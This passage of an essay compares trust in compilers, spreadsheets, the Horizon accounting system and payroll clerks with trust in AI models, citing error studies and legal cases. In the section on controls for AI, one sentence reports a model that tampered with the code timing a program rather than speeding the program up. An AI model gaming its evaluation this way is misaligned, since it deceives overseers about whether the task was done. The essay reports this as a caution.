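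She can also keep the source code, correct it and compile it again. Backus and colleagues describe a programmer who took a one-day course in FORTRAN and then wrote a program in four hours, using 47 statements that the compiler turned into about 1,000 instructions. The output was wrong. He traced the error to one of his own statements, rewrote it and recompiled, without examining the 1,000 instructions. A compiler translates a programmer's mistakes faithfully, just as a spreadsheet calculates a wrong formula, but a mistake is easier to find in 47 readable statements than in 1,000 instructions. If the programmer suspects the compiler instead, she can compile the same source with another one and compare the results. Haldar likens the old resistance to compilers to today's resistance to AI-written code, but a comparison between AI models and compilers has to account for these ways of checking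 and correcting programs.

### What random testing found

Even with these supports, compilers can still contain errors. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), by Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah, describes Csmith, a tool that writes random but valid C programs. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers and at several optimization levels, then ran the results. Each version printed a checksum, a number calculated from the program's final values. A valid program of this kind has only one correct checksum, so if the versions disagreed, the researchers knew that at least one compiler had compiled the program incorrectly, even if they didn't know the correct checksum.

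Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. For example, a version of the GCC compiler that came with the Ubuntu operating system miscompiled a short function that checked whether 1 was greater than 255, so the function returned true.

Programmers can see when a compiler crashes, but they get no warning when it produces wrong code. Compilers therefore share, to some extent, a fault that developers complain of in AI models, though it occurs less often in compilers. Csmith's test programs contained convoluted arithmetic that no person would write, so the number of bugs they exposed is a poor guide to how often a working programmer meets one. But GCC's developers considered some of the bugs serious enough to justify delaying a release. Millions of users had not found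 them because people tend to write similar programs, which test the same parts of a compiler.

Yang and colleagues also tested CompCert, a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and his colleagues built in France along with a mathematical proof that most of it is correct. A computer program called a proof assistant checked every step. In simplified form, the central theorem is:

If compiling source program *S* succeeds and gives *C*, and *S* has no undefined behaviour, then anything *C* does is something that *S* allows.

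This is the same preservation of meaning, but proved for every possible program, whereas a test suite can check only a sample. Csmith found errors in CompCert. Some were in the parts that read and prepare the source code, which the proof did not then cover. Another arose because the mathematical description of one processor left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. But in the parts that the proof covered, about six years of processor time spent testing revealed none of the optimization errors that the researchers had found in every other compiler they tested. Leroy later extended the proof to some of the code where they had found errors.

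A proof of correctness has not been enough to make most programmers switch compilers. In *Formal Verification of a Realistic Compiler* (2009), Leroy reports that programs compiled with CompCert ran about 12% slower than those compiled with GCC at a common optimization setting. CompCert also supports fewer languages and kinds of processor. Some makers of safety-critical systems, such as aircraft controls, have good reason to accept these drawbacks, but most other programmers keep using compilers they know have bugs.

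### When the compiler itself is hostile

Compilers can contain deliberate sabotage as well as accidental errors. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, that somebody could hide malicious code in a compiler where no reader of its source would find it. The trick works because developers usually compile a new version of a compiler with the previous version.

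Thompson imagined altering a compiler to recognise two programs. When it compiled the program that checks users' passwords, it would add a secret password of his own. When it compiled a compiler, it would add both alterations to the result. He could then delete the alterations from the compiler's source code. The source would look clean to anyone who read it, but recompiling it with the altered compiler would produce another altered compiler.

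This attack defeats both careful reading and recompiling from source. Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself". No working programmer could follow that rule, since it would also rule out the assembler and the processor. He suggested that it may matter more to trust the people who wrote the software. In Lee and See's terms, this is trust in purpose, and neither a good record nor a readable process can fully replace it.

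In 2015 security researchers found a real example of this danger in XcodeGhost, an altered copy of Apple's programming tools that developers in China had downloaded from unofficial sites. It added malicious code to the apps they built, including a version of the messaging app WeChat, without changing the developers' own source code.

Reproducible builds are a partial defence. Most people download software that somebody else has compiled, so even if the source code is public, they can't easily tell whether the program on their computer came from it. A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools and instructions gets a bit-for-bit identical file. Several organisations can then compile it separately and compare results. To insert malicious code during compilation without being detected, an attacker has to corrupt all of their builds in the same way. To counter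 Thompson's attack, David A. Wheeler used a related method in which a second, independent compiler helps to check whether the first matches its source.

In 2013, the volunteers behind Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, began a systematic effort to make builds reproducible and found that many programs came out slightly different each time they were compiled. Some files contained the time of compilation, and others depended on the name of a folder or the order in which the computer listed its files. Programmers had relied on such builds for decades without minding, because the differences didn't affect what the programs did. Identical builds became valuable when people wanted to detect tampering. They don't show that a program is correct or harmless, since a malicious line in the public source code will compile to the same malicious instructions everywhere.

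### Whom does a proof convince?

*Mechanizing Proof* (2001), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's study of how people decide to trust computers, traces the history of attempts to prove mathematically that programs and microchips are correct. MacKenzie found that specialists disagreed about what a proof is. Mathematicians usually accept an argument that convinces other mathematicians, even if it skips routine steps. Many computer scientists wanted a formal proof, in which every step follows from a fixed rule and a machine can check it.

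One of the disputes he describes began in 1979, when Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians trust a theorem because other people have read it, taught it and used it in their own work. They thought nobody would do this for proofs about programs, which are long and tedious. Their opponents replied that a machine can check a proof that no person would want to read. CompCert is good evidence for the opponents' side, but testing with Csmith showed why people still had to examine what CompCert's proof left out.

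In the 1980s, researchers at the British Ministry of Defence designed a microprocessor called VIPER for uses where a failure could kill someone, and its promoters said they had proved the design correct. Charter Technologies, which had bought a licence to sell VIPER, sued the ministry in 1991, alleging that this claim was misleading. The mathematical work covered only part of the route from the specification to the circuit, and specialists disagreed about whether it counted as a proof. The company went into liquidation before a court could decide.

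Machine-checked proof also moves some of the trust to the checker, which is itself a compiled program. The checker's designers keep the part that must be correct small enough for other specialists to examine, but at some point they all stop checking and rely on one another.

Tony Hoare helped found the field of program proof in the 1960s. In a 1996 essay, *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, he wrote that he had expected large unproved programs to fail far more often than they did. He attributed their reliability to companies that reviewed their designs, tested heavily, wrote programs to keep working despite faults in other programs, and kept removing errors from products already in wide use.

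## Why are spreadsheets and accounting software trusted when they are often wrong?

Most spreadsheets get little of the review and testing that Hoare credited for the reliability of large programs. Somebody in accounts or sales writes the formulas, looks over the totals and sends the file to colleagues, who act on it. The spreadsheet program is deterministic, so a wrong total comes out the same every time.

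### How often are spreadsheets wrong?

*Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000) collects seven audits of spreadsheets that organisations were using. The accounting firms Coopers & Lybrand and KPMG did two, and Butler did two on spreadsheets that businesses used for tax. Davies and Ikin, Hicks, and Lukasik did the others.

| Audit | Year | Spreadsheets | Share with errors | What counted as an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
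| Davies and Ikin | 1987 | 19 | 21% | Serious errors |
| Butler | 1992 | 273 | 11% | Errors that meant more tax was due |
| Hicks | 1995 | 1 | 100% | Not specified |
| Coopers & Lybrand | 1997 | 23 | 91% | Results wrong by at least 5% |
| KPMG | 1997 | 22 | 91% | Major errors |
| Lukasik | 1998 | 2 | 100% | Not specified |
| Butler | 2000 | 7 | 86% | Errors that meant more tax was due |
| All seven | | 347 | 24% | |
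| 1997 and later | | 54 | 91% | |

Butler's 1992 audit accounts for most of the gap between 24% and 91%. Panko prefers the later figure, 91%, because he thinks most of the older audits used methods that missed most errors. But that figure comes from a small sample of 54 spreadsheets, and 45 of them came from two accounting firms, whose clients may well have paid for an audit because a spreadsheet was large or looked doubtful.

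Laboratory experiments avoid missed errors because the experimenter knows the right answer. In the experiments Panko reviewed, 998 people built 1,170 spreadsheets from written problems, and 51% of the spreadsheets contained errors, although most had only 25 to 50 cells. The table lists some of these experiments. The cell error rate is the share of cells with a mistake of their own, excluding cells that only repeat a wrong number from elsewhere.

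| Who built the spreadsheets | Year | Spreadsheets | Share with errors | Cell error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced developers | 1987 | 27 | 63% | Not reported |
| Undergraduates, alone | 1997 | 42 | 79% | 5.6% |
| Undergraduates, in fours | 1997 | 11 | 64% | 1.9% |
| Undergraduates, simpler task | 1999 | 102 | 35% | 2.2% |
| Experienced MBA students, simpler task | 1999 | 17 | 24% | 1.1% |
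| Undergraduates, alone | 2000 | 35 | 86% | 4.6% |
| Undergraduates, in threes | 2000 | 15 | 27% | 1.0% |
| All experiments | | 1,170 | 51% | |

A cell error rate of 1% sounds harmless, but it compounds. If each of *n* cells has the same independent probability *p* of being wrong, the chance that the spreadsheet contains at least one error is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If *p* is 1%, the chance is about 10% for ten cells, 63% for a hundred, and over 99% for the 480 cells of the payroll sheet.

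Real cells aren't independent, though. The manager probably wrote one overtime formula and copied it down forty rows, so those forty cells are right or wrong together. If she has a dozen columns, each with its own formula, and each formula has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one mistake is only about 11%, although a single mistake could make all forty payslips wrong. Most business spreadsheets are more complicated than hers. In *An auditing protocol for spreadsheet models*, Powell, Baker and Lawson (2008) describe 50 that they audited at Dartmouth College's Tuck School of Business. The median spreadsheet had 1,294 formulas, of which 105 or 193 were distinct, depending on the program used to count them. If each distinct formula had a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one mistake would be 65% or 86%.

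A 2024 news release gave a more alarming figure: "Study finds 94% of business spreadsheets have critical errors." The study, *Spreadsheet quality assurance* by Poon, Lau and colleagues (2023), is a review of earlier research and takes its 94% from papers published in 2007 and 2009. Panko reported the same percentage in 2005 as his average for 88 spreadsheets. Powell, Baker and Lawson (2008) point out in *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors* that 30 of those 88 were first versions of financial models. The auditors had raised "issues" with the developers, who then revised each model about six times before finishing it.

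### How many of the errors matter?

The Tuck researchers found errors in 47 of their 50 spreadsheets and in 1.79% of all formula cells. But more than two-fifths of the faulty cells were formulas with a number typed into them. An overtime formula that contains 1.5, for instance, gives the right pay until the firm changes its overtime rate. The auditors also couldn't ask the developers what the formulas were meant to do.

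In *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets*, Powell, Lawson and Baker (2008) audited 25 spreadsheets from five organisations and checked every suspicious cell with the person who had built the sheet. Of 381 issues, 117 turned out to be errors. Forty-seven of these had no effect on results, often because a formula referred to the wrong cell but that cell happened to hold the right value. The other 70 changed a result. Nine spreadsheets had no errors, and 11 had at least one that changed a result.

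Most of the effects were small. Of the 66 errors whose effect the researchers could express as a percentage, 47 changed the result by less than 10% and four changed it by more than 100%. The largest effect in dollars was over $110 million. Many developers weren't surprised to hear of their mistakes. Some said that the answer was close enough or that nobody used that part of the sheet any more. This suggests that some of their trust was better calibrated than one would infer from the raw error counts, although the researchers did not check whether the answers were close enough. Developers also didn't seem to take more care when the stakes were higher. A rota for doctors and nurses was nearly perfect, while a financial firm's sheets for calculating billions of dollars in tax were hard to follow and prone to error.

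These audits probably understate the problem. The 25 developers were volunteers, and the researchers asked them for a spreadsheet they understood well. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) adds that the auditors of the 50 spreadsheets averaged only 3.25 hours on each and may have missed the kinds of error that software can't detect.

Newer research is more informative about how errors happen than about how common they are. In an experiment in *Kale* (2026), people using an ordinary spreadsheet program made particular errors at rates of 30% to 83%, but the researchers had chosen tasks that made those errors likely. *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure* (Thorne and Collins, 2026) classifies 121 publicly reported failures since 1995. Wrong formulas, typing slips and mishandled data account for 71 of them, and all three occur in every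 period. Newspapers report disasters but not near misses, so the collection can't show how often spreadsheets fail.

### Why do the authors trust their own spreadsheets?

Panko asked 35 business students, each working alone, to build a two-year income statement for an imaginary company in a spreadsheet. All had taken a course on spreadsheets and another that used them heavily. Afterwards, each student estimated the probability that they had made a mistake. The median estimate was 10%, and the mean was 18%, according to Panko (2003), in *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development*. In fact, 86% of the students had made a mistake. When Panko later told a class how few had succeeded and asked who thought they had, well over half raised their hands.

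Another 45 students did the task in groups of three. Only 27% of the groups made an error, and on average they had estimated the chance of one at 13%. Their estimates were closer to the actual error rate than those of students who worked alone. This was mainly because the groups made fewer errors, as their confidence was about the same.

Experienced spreadsheet developers are overconfident too. In a 1987 experiment, nine of them built three spreadsheets each. All nine developers made at least one error, yet on average they said they were "quite confident" that their work was accurate.

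Panko's explanation is that people who build spreadsheets rarely find out how accurate their work was. Expert bridge players see how every hand turns out and review it afterwards, and they judge their own chances well. Blackjack dealers handle just as many cards but have no reason to analyse the results, and they are no better calibrated than anyone else. People who never test their spreadsheets lack feedback in the same way. Catching a few mistakes may even make them more overconfident, because, as Panko (2016) argues in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, people take pride in the errors they fix and have no idea how many remain.

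### Why does everyone else trust them?

Some people who rely on spreadsheets don't fully trust them. In one set of interviews that Powell and colleagues cite, 25 of 44 managers at organisations that relied on spreadsheets agreed that spreadsheet errors were a significant threat to decisions.

Anyone who doubts a figure can read the formula behind it, but few people do so systematically, and it may help less than they expect. Powell and colleagues summarize an experiment by Galletta and others in which people searched spreadsheets for planted errors. The participants found about half, and those who could see the formulas did no better than those who saw only the numbers. Spreadsheets can also hide data. In 2022 the British Ministry of Defence exposed the details of about 18,700 Afghan applicants through a file with hidden rows.

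The arithmetic is also almost always right, and it is the easiest part to check. In 1995 an accountant at Fidelity's Magellan fund entered a $1.3 billion loss without its minus sign. The program correctly treated the positive figure as a gain, and the fund's estimate of what it would pay shareholders was off by $2.6 billion. Repeating the sum on a calculator would have given the same wrong answer. Correct arithmetic is good evidence that the spreadsheet program works, but it is very little evidence that people entered the right figures and formulas.

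When a spreadsheet fails, people usually blame a person. Thorne and Collins found that officials used the phrase "human error" after a design spreadsheet for a children's hospital in Edinburgh specified the wrong ventilation. The health authorities couldn't safely open the finished building, and the repairs cost £16 million. "Human error" doesn't explain why nobody caught the mistake in the eight years it sat in the file. But it protects Excel's reputation, because a manager who blames a colleague's carelessness has no reason to doubt the software or her own files.

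People do sometimes blame the tool. In *Thinking is Bad*, Panko (2008) complains that people wrongly attribute most errors to either spreadsheet technology or sloppiness, when careful people make them too. Either belief lets a careful author keep trusting her own work.

### The program that renamed genes

Sometimes the spreadsheet program itself causes the error. Biologists long used short names for genes, such as SEPT1. If a researcher typed or imported that name into Excel, the program converted it to the date 1 September without warning. Formatting the cell as text afterwards did not restore the name.

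In 2016 Ziemann and colleagues searched 35,175 Excel files that scientists had published with their papers and found damaged gene names throughout the literature. The fault was deterministic. Excel turned SEPT1 into a date every time, so a biologist who knew about it could prevent it by formatting the column as text first. Laboratory work on automation also suggests that people can learn to compensate for a constant fault. But they have to notice it first, and a few dates among thousands of gene names are easy to miss.

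In 2020 the committee that names human genes renamed some of the genes affected by the fault. SEPT1, for example, became SEPTIN1, which Excel does not convert to a date. A 2021 study found that the errors were still appearing in new papers. Microsoft added a setting to turn off the conversion in 2023, almost two decades after the fault became public knowledge. Scientists complained about Excel but kept using it. The committee could solve the problem by renaming genes only because Excel converted the same names for everyone, and this would not have worked if the program had damaged a different gene name each time.

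### Horizon and the sub-postmasters

In the Horizon scandal, the Post Office trusted its accounting software more than the people who used it. It began installing Horizon, which Fujitsu supplied, in British branches in 1999. Sub-postmasters, most of them self-employed and running a branch under contract, entered every sale, payment and delivery of cash. Horizon then calculated how much money the branch should hold. If it calculated £20,000 and the sub-postmaster counted £18,500, the accounts showed a shortfall of £1,500, which the Post Office generally expected the sub-postmaster to pay.

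A shortfall can mean either that £1,500 has gone missing or that the £20,000 figure is wrong. In 2015 a sub-postmaster at Dalmellington in Scotland recorded a transfer of £8,000, but the screen didn't close, so she pressed the key again. Horizon recorded the transfer four times and showed a shortfall of £24,000. The subtraction was correct but one of the figures was wrong, as with Fidelity's dividend, though here the software had produced the wrong figure.

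Faults like this appeared only when the software was in a particular state, which the person at the counter couldn't see, so the same keystrokes might give the right balance one week and a wrong one the next. IBM had collected bug reports from FORTRAN's early users and sent corrections to everyone, but Horizon's users had no such help. Many sub-postmasters who rang the helpline remember being told that nobody else had a problem, although Fujitsu kept a record of known errors.

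Courts trusted the software too. Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, rang the helpline dozens of times about shortfalls he couldn't explain. The Post Office sued him, and he represented himself. In 2007 the High Court decided that Horizon had been working properly and that the missing money was real. Having to pay the Post Office's legal costs of about £321,000 bankrupted him. Seema Misra, a sub-postmaster in Surrey, was pregnant when she was sent to prison in 2010 for stealing £74,000, although no theft had taken place.

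Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters of theft, fraud or false accounting in cases that involved Horizon data. The Post Office itself prosecuted about 700 of them. Some sub-postmasters pleaded guilty to false accounting because they had signed off balances they knew were wrong, which was the only way to open the branch the next morning.

In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser ruled in *Bates v Post Office* that bugs in Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software, had created false shortfalls. He called the original version "not remotely robust" and found that Fujitsu's staff could alter a branch's accounts without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and legislation quashed hundreds more in 2024.

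Faith in computers only partly explains the Horizon cases. The Post Office had money and a reputation to protect, and the Court of Appeal found that it had failed to disclose what it knew about Horizon's problems. It was also the supposed victim, the investigator and the prosecutor in the same cases. But its case against each sub-postmaster depended on judges and juries believing Horizon's figures, which they mostly did for some fifteen years.

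### The presumption that computers work

A change in English law made it easier to rely on computer records in court. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, prosecutors had to show that a computer had been operating properly before they could use its records. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, and the repeal took effect in April 2000, while the Post Office was still installing its Horizon accounting system. Courts then applied an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise, which they had used for devices such as traffic lights.

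The Law Commission, which advises on reforming the law, had recommended the repeal in 1997. It argued that section 69 had become impractical as computers grew more complex. It also relied on the view that most computer errors are either immediately obvious or caused by data entry mistakes. People assume roughly the same about spreadsheets, often correctly, but the assumption was wrong for Horizon, whose errors looked exactly like missing cash.

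A defendant can rebut the presumption by producing some evidence of a fault, and the prosecution must then prove that the computer was reliable. But a sub-postmaster could only say that the balance was wrong, and the records that might have supported her belonged to Fujitsu and the Post Office.

Restoring section 69 as it was would be impractical, because criminal courts now use phone records and other digital evidence every day, and few could hear from an engineer each time. In 2021 the barrister Paul Marshall and a group of lawyers and computer scientists proposed a compromise in which a party that relies on a computer system would disclose the system's known faults and how its operators had dealt with them. In January 2025, more than five years after Fraser's judgment, the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on changing the presumption, which was still in force when the call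 closed that April.

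## How do people delegate to staff whose thinking they cannot inspect?

English courts presume that a computer was working correctly, but few employers would presume the same of a new payroll clerk. The clerk isn't deterministic, and his manager can't observe his thinking, although she may overestimate how well she understands it. Firms have nevertheless trusted clerks with wages and bank accounts for centuries. They rely on controls that don't require knowing what the clerk is thinking, such as references, a second signature, an audit and the threat of dismissal. Some of these controls also work on an AI model, but others work only on someone with a career and an income to lose.

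### Hidden information and hidden effort

Economists call the manager's difficulty a principal-agent problem. A principal (here the manager) delegates work to an agent (here the clerk) whose interests differ from hers and who knows things she doesn't. "Agent" in this older sense means anyone who acts for somebody else.

Part of the problem is hidden information. An applicant for a payroll job knows how careful he is, but the manager interviewing him doesn't. Once hired, he may discover that one supervisor signs timesheets without reading them, and not tell the manager. The other part is hidden effort. Suppose he is meant to compare every timesheet with the shift rota. If he skips this in a month when all the timesheets are right, his payslips will be identical to those of a clerk who checked. A wrong payslip doesn't prove that he was lazy either, because the rota may have been wrong.

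In *The Social Control of Impersonal Trust* (1987), the sociologist Susan Shapiro explains why principals often can't check the work themselves. The work may happen far away or in secret, and its results may not appear for years, as with a pension. Often the principal hired an expert because she couldn't judge the work. A car owner can ask the mechanic for the parts he replaced, but she won't know whether they were worn out.

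Economists propose four remedies: selection, incentives, monitoring and sanction. Selection deals with hidden information. The manager can ask for a payroll qualification, ring the applicant's last employer and test the applicant on old timesheets.

Incentives are harder to get right. She could pay the clerk an extra £200 for every month without a correction, but that would partly reward luck, and it would give him a reason to talk colleagues out of reporting mistakes. Many firms simply pay a salary and count on the clerk wanting to keep it. That works only if somebody looks at his work now and then and he would lose something if caught. In a simplified model, a clerk who cares only about money will do the checking if

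*qL* > *c*

where *c* is what the effort of checking costs him, *q* is how much skipping it raises his chance of dismissal, and *L* is what dismissal would cost him. If the comparison with the rota takes two hours that he values at £50 in total, and dismissal would cost him £5,000 in lost wages, he will do it as long as skipping it raises his chance of dismissal by more than one percentage point. The manager therefore doesn't have to repeat all his work. A few checks that he can't predict may be enough.

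Most clerks aren't this calculating. Shapiro objects to economic models in which agents cheat whenever they would benefit, because people can have an opportunity to cheat without taking it, and she asks why they so rarely cheat. Sanctions also do little to prevent honest mistakes. A clerk who works hard but has misunderstood the overtime rule will keep misapplying it, however much he fears losing his job.

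### Trust saves the work of prediction

No set of controls covers everything a clerk might do. He could misread a tax notice, add a fake employee to the payroll, resign the day before payday or tell his friends what the director earns. The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann thought that trust exists to help people deal with so many possibilities. In *Trust and Power* (Luhmann, 2017), a translation of two books from 1968 and 1975, he describes trust as a way to "prune the future" to a size that people can handle in the present.

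*Trust as a Social Reality* (Lewis and Weigert, 1985) distinguishes trust from prediction. The manager could in principle collect information about the clerk and estimate the probability of each mishap, but she would never finish. Trusting him means acting as if some of the things that could go wrong won't. Her evidence about him supports this decision without fully justifying it, and Lewis and Weigert call the remaining step a leap. On their account, distrust also simplifies life, because someone who distrusts already knows to be suspicious and to monitor. Banning AI models from payroll therefore saves a firm as much thought as letting them do everything.

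Luhmann later separated trust from confidence in *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust* (Luhmann, 2000). He says people have confidence when they don't consider an alternative, as when they leave the house in the morning without a weapon. They trust when they choose a risk they could have avoided, such as buying a used car or leaving a babysitter alone in the flat. If things go wrong, people who had confidence blame something outside themselves, while people who trusted regret their own choice. This is a narrower use of "trust" than Lee and See's.

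Luhmann's distinction between confidence and trust wasn't about software, but it suggests one reason why AI models get more scrutiny than compilers. Few programmers think of using a compiler as a decision, since the alternative is to write machine code. Using an AI model is still visibly a choice, and people who make it can expect to be asked about it. Luhmann thought that confidence turns into trust when people see that they could avoid the relationship, and that trust can turn into confidence when they feel they have no say. The AI summaries that now appear above search results may be an example of trust turning into confidence, since many people read them without having asked for them.

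### Three ways of producing trust

In a 1986 paper on the United States between 1840 and 1920, the American sociologist Lynne Zucker described three sources of trust between people who do business. Bachmann and Zaheer reprint the paper in *Landmark Papers on Trust*.

Process-based trust comes from past dealings, as when a manager trusts a clerk who has paid everyone correctly for six years. Characteristic-based trust comes from who somebody is, including their family, religion or ethnic background. Relying on it has often amounted to discrimination, but a milder version is hard to avoid. The manager assumes that any adult who has had a job will query a timesheet with 300 hours in one week, although she has never asked the clerk whether he would. Institution-based trust comes from formal arrangements such as professional certificates, regulations and insurance, which allow her to deal with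 a stranger.

Zucker argued that immigration, internal migration and the rapid turnover of firms weakened trust based on past dealings, and that institutions replaced much of it. In an example from Lewis and Weigert, a manufacturer's warranty makes people willing to buy a new appliance from a shop assistant they have never met.

The British sociologist Anthony Giddens made a similar argument about knowledge. In *The Consequences of Modernity* (Giddens, 1990), he describes how modern institutions lift social relations out of their local settings, partly through expert systems. By this he means bodies of technical and professional expertise, not the computer programs of the same name. Somebody who climbs the stairs at home relies on architects and builders she has never met and on calculations she couldn't follow. She trusts the system that trained and supervised them. The forty people on the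 payroll are in the same position, since most have never seen the tax tables.

### Guardians and their limits

Shapiro uses the term "guardians of trust" for the people and rules that make it reasonable to rely on strangers. A payroll clerk in a well-run firm works under several of them. Conflict-of-interest rules forbid him to process his own pay rise. He prepares the payments and somebody else approves them, so he would need an accomplice to steal. The firm may rotate staff between jobs, which breaks up any such partnership. A professional body can strike him off. Auditors examine the books, sometimes without warning, and colleagues can report him. If he steals anyway, the firm may have insurance that pays out for employee theft.

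But guardians are agents too, and they have the same opportunities to cheat or be careless. Shapiro notes that a single client may provide half of an accounting firm's revenue, so an honest but unfavorable report could cost the firm a lot of money. Möllering (2005) makes the more general point that people who base their trust on institutions have to trust those institutions.

In 2013 the British supermarket chain Morrisons gave payroll data on nearly 100,000 employees to Andrew Skelton, a senior internal auditor, to pass to its external auditors, KPMG. Skelton, who had a grudge against Morrisons over a disciplinary matter, kept a copy and later published it online. He had access to the data only because of the audit, which was itself a safeguard.

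Controls also make delegation less useful. Shapiro calls this a paradox, because people hire agents for their judgement and then write rules that stop them from using it. She quotes a criminologist who told accountants that controls strict enough to prevent all embezzlement would also prevent most business. A manager who must approve each step an AI agent takes has the same problem, and may find it quicker to do the job herself.

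### Which controls carry over to an AI model?

| Control | Payroll clerk | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Has passed payroll exams | Has test scores, many published by its developer |
| References | One or two former employers | Many users of the same version |
| Probation | Months of supervised work | A trial on past payrolls |
| Separation of duties | Can't approve payments he prepares | Software withholds permission to pay |
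| Reputation | His own | The developer's |
| Fear of dismissal | Would lose his income | None |
| Duty to speak up | Part of the job | Depends on training and instructions |

Credentials are weaker evidence of competence for an AI model than for a person. An exam samples a small part of what a clerk needs to know, and employers assume from long experience of people that somebody who can answer the hard questions can also do the easy things that nobody tests. An AI model may do well in a tax exam and then overlook a column in a timesheet. Its developer may also have trained it on text that included the exam questions. Shapiro's worry about inspectors who depend on the people they inspect also applies, since developers run many of the published tests on their own models.

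References and probation can work better for AI models than for people. A former employer may praise a clerk to get rid of him, but thousands of strangers have no such motive to praise a model, though few of them will have used it for payroll. The manager can also have the model process last year's 480 timesheets in an afternoon, which no clerk would agree to do, and compare its figures with the payslips she knows to be right. She learns less from this trial about cases that didn't arise last year, such as the firm's first employee on shared parental leave. The model may also repeat a mistake she has corrected unless somebody changes its instructions or stores the correction where it can use it, whereas a clerk will usually remember.

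Separation of duties carries over best to AI because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. If the payment system won't release money without the manager's approval, the same check applies whether a wrong figure came from a thief, a tired clerk or a language model.

Fear of dismissal doesn't apply to an AI model. The firm can cancel its subscription, but the model has no wages to lose, so *L* is zero and *qL* can't exceed *c* however closely the manager watches. Monitoring can still catch errors, but it doesn't deter them. Developers use something like incentives during training, when they reward some outputs and penalise others, but the manager has no part in that, and the rewards can misfire much like the clerk's bonus. In 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported that a model asked to make a program run faster had instead tampered with the code that timed it.

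A clerk has only one employer at a time and cares a great deal about that employer's opinion of him. With an AI, the reputation at stake is that of the company that developed it. A developer with millions of customers would barely notice losing one firm of forty people, though it would notice a pattern of complaints.

An AI model can point out that a timesheet looks odd, and the manager can tell it to do so. But it normally sees only what she gives it. The clerk, who eats lunch with the warehouse staff, may know that the man claiming overtime was on holiday. Speaking up also isn't enough by itself, as the sub-postmasters who rang the Horizon helpline found.

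### Many copies, one fault

A second pair of eyes helps only if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. The chance that a wrong payslip gets through is

*P*(payslip wrong) × *P*(checker misses it, given that it is wrong)

Suppose the clerk gets 5% of payslips wrong and his supervisor misses 10% of the errors. Then one payslip in 200 goes out wrong. Now suppose an AI model prepares the payslips with the same error rate and a second copy checks them. If the errors come from misreading the overtime rule, the second copy will probably misread it too. If it misses 80% of the errors, one payslip in 25 goes out wrong, although the firm appears to have kept its two-stage check.

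Using a different developer's model as the checker is only a limited safeguard, because the two models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared the answers of several hundred models. On one widely used test, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

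People also share faults. Two clerks who attended the same bad training course may both misread a rule, and staff who all work from one faulty spreadsheet will get the same wrong answer. But employees usually differ in their schooling, previous jobs and recent experiences, and a firm gets that variety without planning for it. With AI models, the firm has to arrange a different kind of check, such as a formula that recalculates gross pay or a review by someone who knows the staff.

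Identical copies are easier to correct, however, than a staff of fifty clerks, each of whom would need retraining. Once somebody finds the fault and corrects the instructions, every copy gets the correction at once, much as every FORTRAN installation got the same correction cards.

### When the track record belongs to an earlier model

An employer can use a clerk's record to judge how he will work next month because he will still be the same person, even if his mood varies. With an AI model, the developer can substitute a different version overnight and keep the same name. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 the same questions about whether a number was prime, and accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. Critics of an earlier draft argued that the model hadn't lost a skill, because neither version really tested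 for factors and the newer one just tended to guess differently. Either way, a user's good results in March would have been a poor guide to the model's performance in June.

Newer versions usually do better on average, but they can still make new mistakes on the task a firm has tested. Some developers let business customers keep using a fixed version for a while, and a manager can rerun her trial on the old timesheets before she switches.

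Large organisations have always posed a weaker version of this problem. Shapiro observed that a customer's long relationship with a bank may be partly an illusion, because banks merge and change their managers while keeping the same name. A firm that outsources its payroll to a bureau may get a different clerk each year without being told, but the contract, the supervisor and the bureau's liability for mistakes usually remain in place.

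### Who answers for the mistake?

If the clerk underpays somebody, the firm owes the difference. In common-law countries, an employer is also generally liable to outsiders for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose and supervised them carefully. This rule, called vicarious liability, has limits. When about 9,000 Morrisons employees sued over the published payroll data, the UK Supreme Court decided in 2020 that the company wasn't vicariously liable, because Skelton had been pursuing a personal vendetta rather than his employer's business.

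The best-known ruling on a chatbot's mistake is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the date of the ticket. The reply linked to a page that contradicted it. Moffatt bought two flights and applied in time, but Air Canada refused the reduction.

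Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

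To prove negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to show a duty of care, a misleading statement, carelessness by Air Canada, reasonable reliance on the statement and a resulting loss. Rivers found all five. On reliance, he saw no reason why a customer should check one part of a company's website against another. Moffatt had paid C$1,630.36 for flights that would have cost C$979.48 at the bereavement rate, so Rivers awarded the difference of C$650.88 in damages. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

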